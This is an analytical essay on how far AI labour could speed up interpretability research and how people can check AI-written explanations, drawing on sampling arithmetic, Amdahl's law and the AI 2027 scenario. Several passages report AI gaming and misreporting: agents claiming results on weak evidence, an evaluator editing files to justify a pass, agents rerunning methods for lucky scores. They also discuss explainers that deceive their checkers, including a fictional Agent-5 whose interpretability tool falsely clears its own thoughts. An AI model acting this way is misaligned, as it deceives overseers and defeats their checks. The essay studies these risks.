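People can't check every explanation, so they have to check a sample. Suppose an AI system labels a million features, and a person checks 300 of them at random and finds no mistakes. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the chance that all 300 pass is

$$(1 - p)^{300}$$

For $p$ = 1% this is 0.049. If the error rate were 1% or more, the checks would therefore have produced at least one failure at least about 95% of the time, so the person can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, after $n$ checks without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly $3/n$.

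An error rate of 1% is good for a day-to-day research tool, but across a million labels it still means 10,000 wrong ones. A sample of 300 labels is even less helpful for judging a particular feature, because each feature had only a 0.03% chance of being checked. If a model's safety depends on one feature, such as one that is active when the model hides information, then almost certainly nobody checked its label.

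Checking more labels improves the odds of finding rare errors only slowly. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten wrong labels in a million, a person would have to check about 259,000. At ten minutes each, that is more than 20 years of full-time work. This calculation also assumes that the checker recognizes every wrong label. If the checker misses half of them, 300 labels passing the check shows only that the error rate is probably below 2%, or 20,000 labels in a million.

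People could instead choose which features to check. Barez and colleagues recommend using automation for breadth and people for depth. For example, an AI system would label all the features, and people would investigate those whose labels sound relevant to safety. This lets people spend their time on the features that seem most important, but it relies on the labels they are trying to check. If 100 features are involved in deception and the labels are right 90% of the time, ten of them could have harmless labels, and no one would look at them. People could avoid this by choosing features based on what happens when someone changes them, because a feature that strongly affects whether a model is honest would stand out whatever its label.

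### Three kinds of explainer

How useful these checks are depends on why the explainer makes mistakes. If its mistakes are random, sampling works as described, separate copies make different mistakes, and the average error on one set of features is a fair guide to the error on another. Even then, the mistakes may be concentrated in features that are rare or hard to describe.

An explainer is harder to check if developers reward it for explanations that look good, because its mistakes will tend to be ones the check misses. Suppose a wrong explanation passes a test 5% of the time by luck. If the explainer writes 20 wrong explanations of a feature and keeps the one that scores best, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A pass is then much weaker evidence that the explanation is right. Training the explainer on the score has the same effect across many features.

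The explainer doesn't need to intend any of this. Bai and colleagues found that research agents often reported positive results on weak evidence, and their own evaluator did something similar when it edited files to justify a pass. One remedy is to keep some tests out of training and use them only for the final check. A person can also use a different kind of test. For example, if training rewarded the explainer for predicting activations, the person can check its explanations with an intervention. A sample of 300 is then informative again, as long as the tests stay secret and nobody uses the results too many times to choose between explainers.

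If an AI is trying to mislead people with its explanations, finding no errors in a sample of its claims is not good evidence that the important ones are true, and neither is agreement between copies of the AI. Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability "Low" on robustness to deception.

### Whether checking is easier than discovering

One view is that people can check explanations they could never have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Interpretability has similar cases. A small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face used a method based on Fourier transforms, which Sharkey and colleagues say researchers understood only in retrospect. That idea was hard to find, but once someone has it, others can test whether the numbers inside the network fit it. Similarly, a person who would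 never have guessed that a neuron responds to "pr" inside Base64 can decode the addresses and look for it.

The opposite view is that checking is the hard part. Sharkey and colleagues say it is often difficult to tell a faithful explanation from one that is only plausible, and they cite convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. People also disagree about what makes a good check. Human judges of HYVE's experiments agreed almost perfectly on whether it had described a task correctly, but much less on whether an experiment tested the hypothesis. Barez and colleagues warn that people may struggle to inspect an automated system's comprehensive analysis, and they list automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine reports, among the risks of such systems.

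Both views are right about some claims. A person can test the predictions of "This neuron responds to 'pr'" in minutes, and a single clear failure would count against the claim. "Nothing in this model represents a plan to deceive" is about everything in the network, so no single experiment can confirm it, and even many failed searches may only mean that the searches were poor. Auditors usually need claims of this second type, so the encouraging examples are weaker evidence about safety than they seem.

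The wording of an explanation also affects how easy it is to check, which is one reason Huang and colleagues would prefer a program to English. A program can replace the part of the network it describes, and then anyone can see whether the network still behaves the same way. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case from 2020 in which researchers replaced the curve detectors in an image network with parts they wrote by hand.

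A replacement test needs no judge to interpret vague wording, and it is harder to pass with an explanation that only sounds right. But it covers only the inputs tried, and a program that reproduces a large part of a frontier model could be too long for a person to understand.

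## Whether AI labour could turn years of progress into months

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* needs AI-written explanations to be true and to arrive quickly. In the scenario, Agent-4 makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week. It arrives in September 2027 and the committee votes in October, perhaps four to eight weeks later. If interpretability moved at the same pace, Agent-4 would do four to eight years of ordinary research in that time, which makes it more plausible that it could have mostly solved interpretability.

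This is an inference, because the scenario gives a multiplier only for algorithmic progress, not for interpretability. Agent-4's 300,000 copies think at about 50 times human speed, which amounts to the thinking of 15 million people. Even so, algorithmic progress speeds up only about 50 times, because the copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

The multiplier also doesn't measure how much research remains. *AI 2027* describes a field that would reach its limits after five to ten years of human work. With a multiplier of 100, AI systems would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days and then stop. If interpretability would take people 30 years to solve, eight years of progress in eight weeks would leave most of the problem unsolved.

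A more modest claim is that AI labour could produce five years of interpretability progress in three months, a 20-fold speed-up. This claim is easier to examine.

### Why the slow steps set the pace

Suppose AI takes over a share $p$ of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does that share $s$ times faster. The rest takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is then

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

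Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With $s = 50$, automating 80% of the work gives a speed-up of 4.6, and automating 95% gives 14.5. The table shows how long five years of progress would take.

| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Speed-up if it goes 50 times faster | Speed-up if it takes no time at all | Time for five years of progress, at 50 times |
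|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 31 months |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 | 13 months |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 | 4 months |
| 97% | 7.9 | 20.2 | 33 | 3 months |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 | 1.8 months |

Fitting five years of progress into three months would take a 20-fold speed-up, and AI would have to take over about 97% of the work to achieve it. Faster AI can't make up for a much lower share, because the remaining work would still take as long as it does now. If AI did 80% of the work instantly, research would be only five times faster.

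Different steps will speed up by different amounts. Take a hypothetical study that takes a person 100 days: 50 for coding and analysis, 20 waiting for experiments, 20 checking the results and 10 deciding what to do next. If agents do the coding and analysis 50 times faster, the study takes 51 days, about half as long. If waiting and checking also go four times faster and decisions twice as fast, it takes 16 days, a speed-up of about 6. Coding and analysis then take only one of those days, so making them even faster would hardly matter.

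The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that the mix of work stays the same, and cheap labour could change it. Agents might run a thousand crude experiments where a person would run one careful one, and they could do analyses that nobody had time for before. But this extra work helps only if it replaces some of the slow steps.

### What people have measured

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI speeds up interpretability as a whole. The closest evidence comes from a neighbouring field, training models to behave better. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could fix ten known failings of language models, such as deception and flattery. For each failing, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training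 method, used it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. The agents could read and build on one another's results.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If the original model scores 0.6 and the retrained one 0.9, the method has closed 75% of the gap to a score of 1. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which penalises methods that improve only some of them. For example, a method that closes 75% of one gap and 3% of another gets √(0.75 × 0.03) = 15%, while an arithmetic mean would give it 39%.

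The agents' best methods improved all ten failings, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten retrained models got worse at following instructions, although not by enough to fail the study's check on general ability.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the failings. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%.

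This result is impressive, but it isn't a measured speed-up. The researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The clearest difference was in cost. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $130, not counting the GPUs, while one researcher cost $1,200 for a full eight hours at $150 an hour. To measure a speed-up, someone would have to let the researchers run experiments too and time how long they took to match the agents.

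Anthropic has also measured how much of its own research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

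Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the whole would go only 1.35 times faster if the rest took as long as before. Suppose Claude does the 26% at 50 times human speed and doubles the speed of another 64%, while the last 10% doesn't change. The total time falls to 0.26/50 + 0.64/2 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43 of what it was, a speed-up of about 2.4. Those speeds are invented, and the index may not measure shares of people's time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the industry has no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI systems to rate AI-generated work is risky. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is probably more informative than the level, since it suggests the share could soon be much higher.

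Anthropic's staff give a higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent put output with Claude Mythos Preview at about four times the usual, according to gentic.news's summary of an essay by the company. Progress may not rise as much as output, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the code, which Anthropic calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

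### Computing power

*AI 2027* treats computing power as the main limit on AI research. In its scenario, Agent-3 gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed in March 2027, but algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold. By June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run Agent-3's copies and 25% for experiments.

Interpretability may suffer less from this, because most of its experiments run an existing model instead of training a new one. Testing HYVE took little computing power, and so did training an activation oracle. Chen and colleagues' agents did train models, but they needed only about 75 GPU hours of training for the roughly 150 methods they scored on each failing. A company could give thousands of such agents enough computing power without delaying its next model much.

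This reply is strongest for small models and narrow questions. To map a whole frontier model, researchers would have to run it on billions of tokens and train very large dictionaries of features, and even the 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 lost much of what the model could do. To learn how a mechanism forms, they also have to retrain models. Some experiments take a long time whatever the budget. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failings may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so agents could not study them by trying hundreds of ideas in 30-minute runs.

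Company leaders also decide how much computing power interpretability gets. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, of which interpretability is only one part. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A company that wanted faster interpretability could raise the share quickly, as OpenBrain does for alignment in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The limit on computing power therefore looks easier to relax for interpretability than for the rest of AI research, as long as the company's leaders are willing to reallocate it.

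### Access to the models that matter

Anyone can study a model whose developer has published the weights, including large ones such as the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. But the most important safety questions concern the newest models, and only their developers can look inside those. Without that access, an outside lab couldn't examine them even with a million AI researchers.

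Some interpretability experiments need more than a model's final weights. The agents in *Mechanist* needed copies of a model saved throughout training to see when its belief heads form. They chose the Pythia and OLMo models, which are far from the frontier, because their developers had published such copies.

Being inside a company let Chen and colleagues run an experiment that an outside team couldn't have attempted. Their main experiments used open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, but through a programme run by Anthropic they could also ask Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, from before it had received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the copy to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model after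 Anthropic's full training.

Companies can remove this obstacle if they want to. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. OpenBrain similarly vets several dozen outside researchers and brings them in. A company working on its own model loses no time to access restrictions, but they limit how many people can check its claims.

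### Human checking

Suppose AI agents did all the research and people only checked it. If checking a result takes 10% of the time people would have needed to produce it, research can become at most 10 times faster, however fast the agents are. Agents that work 50 times faster than people could make research 20 times faster only if checking took at most 3% of the time people would have needed to produce the result.

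Some checks are quick enough to keep up with much faster research. In the test by Bai and colleagues, human reviewers took 2.2 hours on average to check a study. If the study would take a person three months, or about 500 hours, the check takes 0.4% as long. But those reviewers mostly checked whether the code, the numbers and the report agreed with each other. Finding out whether an explanation is right can take longer than writing it. The first two explanations of how small networks had learned group operations each went about a year before another team showed that it was incomplete.

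The volume of AI output would also make the research harder for people to follow. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents writing 1,000 tokens a second each would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time readers would get through about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that. Agent-4, the AI in the *AI 2027* scenario, would be harder still to follow. *AI 2027* puts human thinking at 10 words a second, so 300,000 copies at 50 times that speed would think about 13 trillion words a day. The same thousand readers would see one word in 130,000.

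Instead of reading all of that, people could read the conclusions and test the important ones, with AI systems doing the first pass. Anthropic already works this way when it looks for harmful behaviour by its agents. Mint reports that an automatic system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious reach a person. Such a filter helps only if it picks out the transcripts that most need a person's attention. People may also stop looking carefully. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation, in which people double-check less and less after the first few results turn out fine.

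Agents under pressure to produce results sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, partly because a separate program scored the methods and the agents never saw the test questions. Adding more agents may not make them more honest. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a study in which teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

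In the race ending of *AI 2027*, faster interpretability makes things worse. Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 builds, supplies an interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The Oversight Committee gets its results in record time and draws the wrong conclusion. The scenario is fictional, but the same reasoning applies to any tool that people can test only on easy cases.

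### Choosing what to study

When experiments are scarce, a researcher makes more progress by choosing better ones. *AI 2027* therefore assumes that a multiplier above about 25 requires better judgement than the best human researchers have about which experiments to run, in what order, and what to learn from each. It describes these figures as highly uncertain.

Current models have some of this judgement. gentic.news reports that, in Anthropic's comparison of choices made during research sessions, the best model's next step beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well.

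Both results concern choices made within a problem that somebody had already set. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people chose the ten failings and the benchmarks that define success, which were probably the most important decisions in the project. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to new tests. Interpretability has no agreed set of benchmarks to give the agents. An agent that optimised its explanations for the usual simulation or detection scores could raise those scores quickly while learning little about the network, as the results for random networks suggest.

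Deciding when to give up on an approach is harder. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, both agents dropped good ideas after a few hours and spent days writing up weak results. An agent that abandons the right idea early will reach the wrong conclusion even if it works 50 times faster.

### Whether interpretability needs a new idea

More labour helps most when researchers know what work to do but have too much of it. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning, interpretability is in this position, because the remaining work would largely be labelling neurons and tracing their connections. But Sharkey and colleagues call finding the right way to divide a network into parts a central unsolved problem. If researchers still lack one, even a million agents could end up labelling the wrong parts.

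Agents tend to stay close to what others have published. In Chen and colleagues' runs, 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy used the same approach, taken from a well-known paper, and 95% of those for power-seeking belonged to one family. The agents' scores kept improving while the variety of their ideas stayed flat or shrank slightly. Removing the agents' survey of earlier research seemed to hurt their results. The share of the gap they closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each condition had only one run. If agents depend this much on existing methods, they will probably be less useful where no method exists.

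Running more attempts makes a new idea more likely only if the attempts differ from each other. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 would find the missing idea. Then 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of finding it. If the agents' 10,000 attempts are small variations on 50 distinct ones, the chance is about 0.5%.

Agents can be pushed to be more original. Chen and colleagues ran two more searches in which a language model rejected any method it didn't rate as novel enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, while the human ideas averaged 36 and 41. The new methods scored at least as well as the old ones on the benchmarks. On the automated audit, the power-seeking method did much better and the sycophancy method did worse. A language model's novelty rating is weak evidence that an idea is new, but the result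 counts against the view that agents can only repeat what they have read.

### Expecting months

The case for fast progress rests mainly on how quickly AI systems are improving. Lermen gives a simple model. If the rate at which AI research ability $C$ grows is proportional to the ability itself,

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC$$

then ability grows exponentially, because better AI researchers build even better ones. Understanding a network doesn't feed back into research ability as directly, but interpretability can still use each new generation of AI researchers.

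Suppose AI makes interpretability research twice as fast today, and the pace doubles every three months. After a year, research would be 32 times as fast as it would be without AI. That year would contain about 11 years of progress, almost six of them in the last three months, with no sudden breakthrough. The first three months would contain only about nine months of progress, so anyone judging by them would badly underestimate what was coming.

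This argument depends on nothing else limiting the pace. If agents can do 80% of the work and people must do the rest at their usual speed, a year yields less than five years of progress, however fast the agents are. People who expect fast progress reply that the agents' share is rising, as the jump in Anthropic's index shows, and that AI can take over checking, direction and ideas just as it took over coding. That is plausible for each step taken alone, but a 20-fold speed-up requires it to be true of nearly all of them.

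The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic has sketched. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because energy or chips run short. In the second, efficiency keeps rising while people keep control of the direction, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without human help. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, since it sees no flattening so far. In the second future, the company would still have only 100 people to decide which of its findings to trust.

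### Expecting years

Lermen agrees that AI research may accelerate rapidly but is more pessimistic about interpretability, which he counts as part of alignment research. Capabilities research has tests with clear answers, such as whether code runs or a proof is correct, so developers can train AI systems to do it well. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, the best published score rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Alignment research mostly lacks such tests, and some of its questions are conceptual, such as what it would mean for a model to be aligned. Lermen mentions one partial exception in interpretability, a benchmark that compares SAE methods on a small model.

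Chen and colleagues found that agents made quick progress on alignment where good benchmarks existed, which shows that the gap isn't fixed. But they limit their claim to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Some of the most dangerous failings may also have no benchmark, because weaker models never showed them clearly enough for anyone to build one.

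Only some interpretability work has a test that an agent could optimise. Agents can already test whether a label predicts a feature's activations, whether a circuit reproduces a behaviour, or whether an explanation matches a planted mechanism. A 20-fold speed-up on such work seems realistic within a few years, and AI has probably already exceeded that for writing labels. But OpenBrain needs to know whether a new model secretly has goals of its own, and nobody has a test of this kind for that question. A faster agent would produce more evidence, but people would still need time to work out what would count as an answer.

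Interpretability's speed also matters less than its speed relative to the rest of AI research. Suppose agents automate 80% of interpretability and make it 4.6 times faster, while algorithmic progress becomes 50 times faster, as it does with Agent-4. In one month, interpretability would advance by less than five months' worth of progress while algorithms advanced by more than four years' worth. Years of interpretability progress would then take months, but people would still understand the newest model less well than before.

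The slowdown ending avoids this at first, because OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. But by February 2028, Safer-3 speeds up AI research by a factor of 200. If people still did 3% of the work in interpretability, that field could speed up by a factor of at most about 33.
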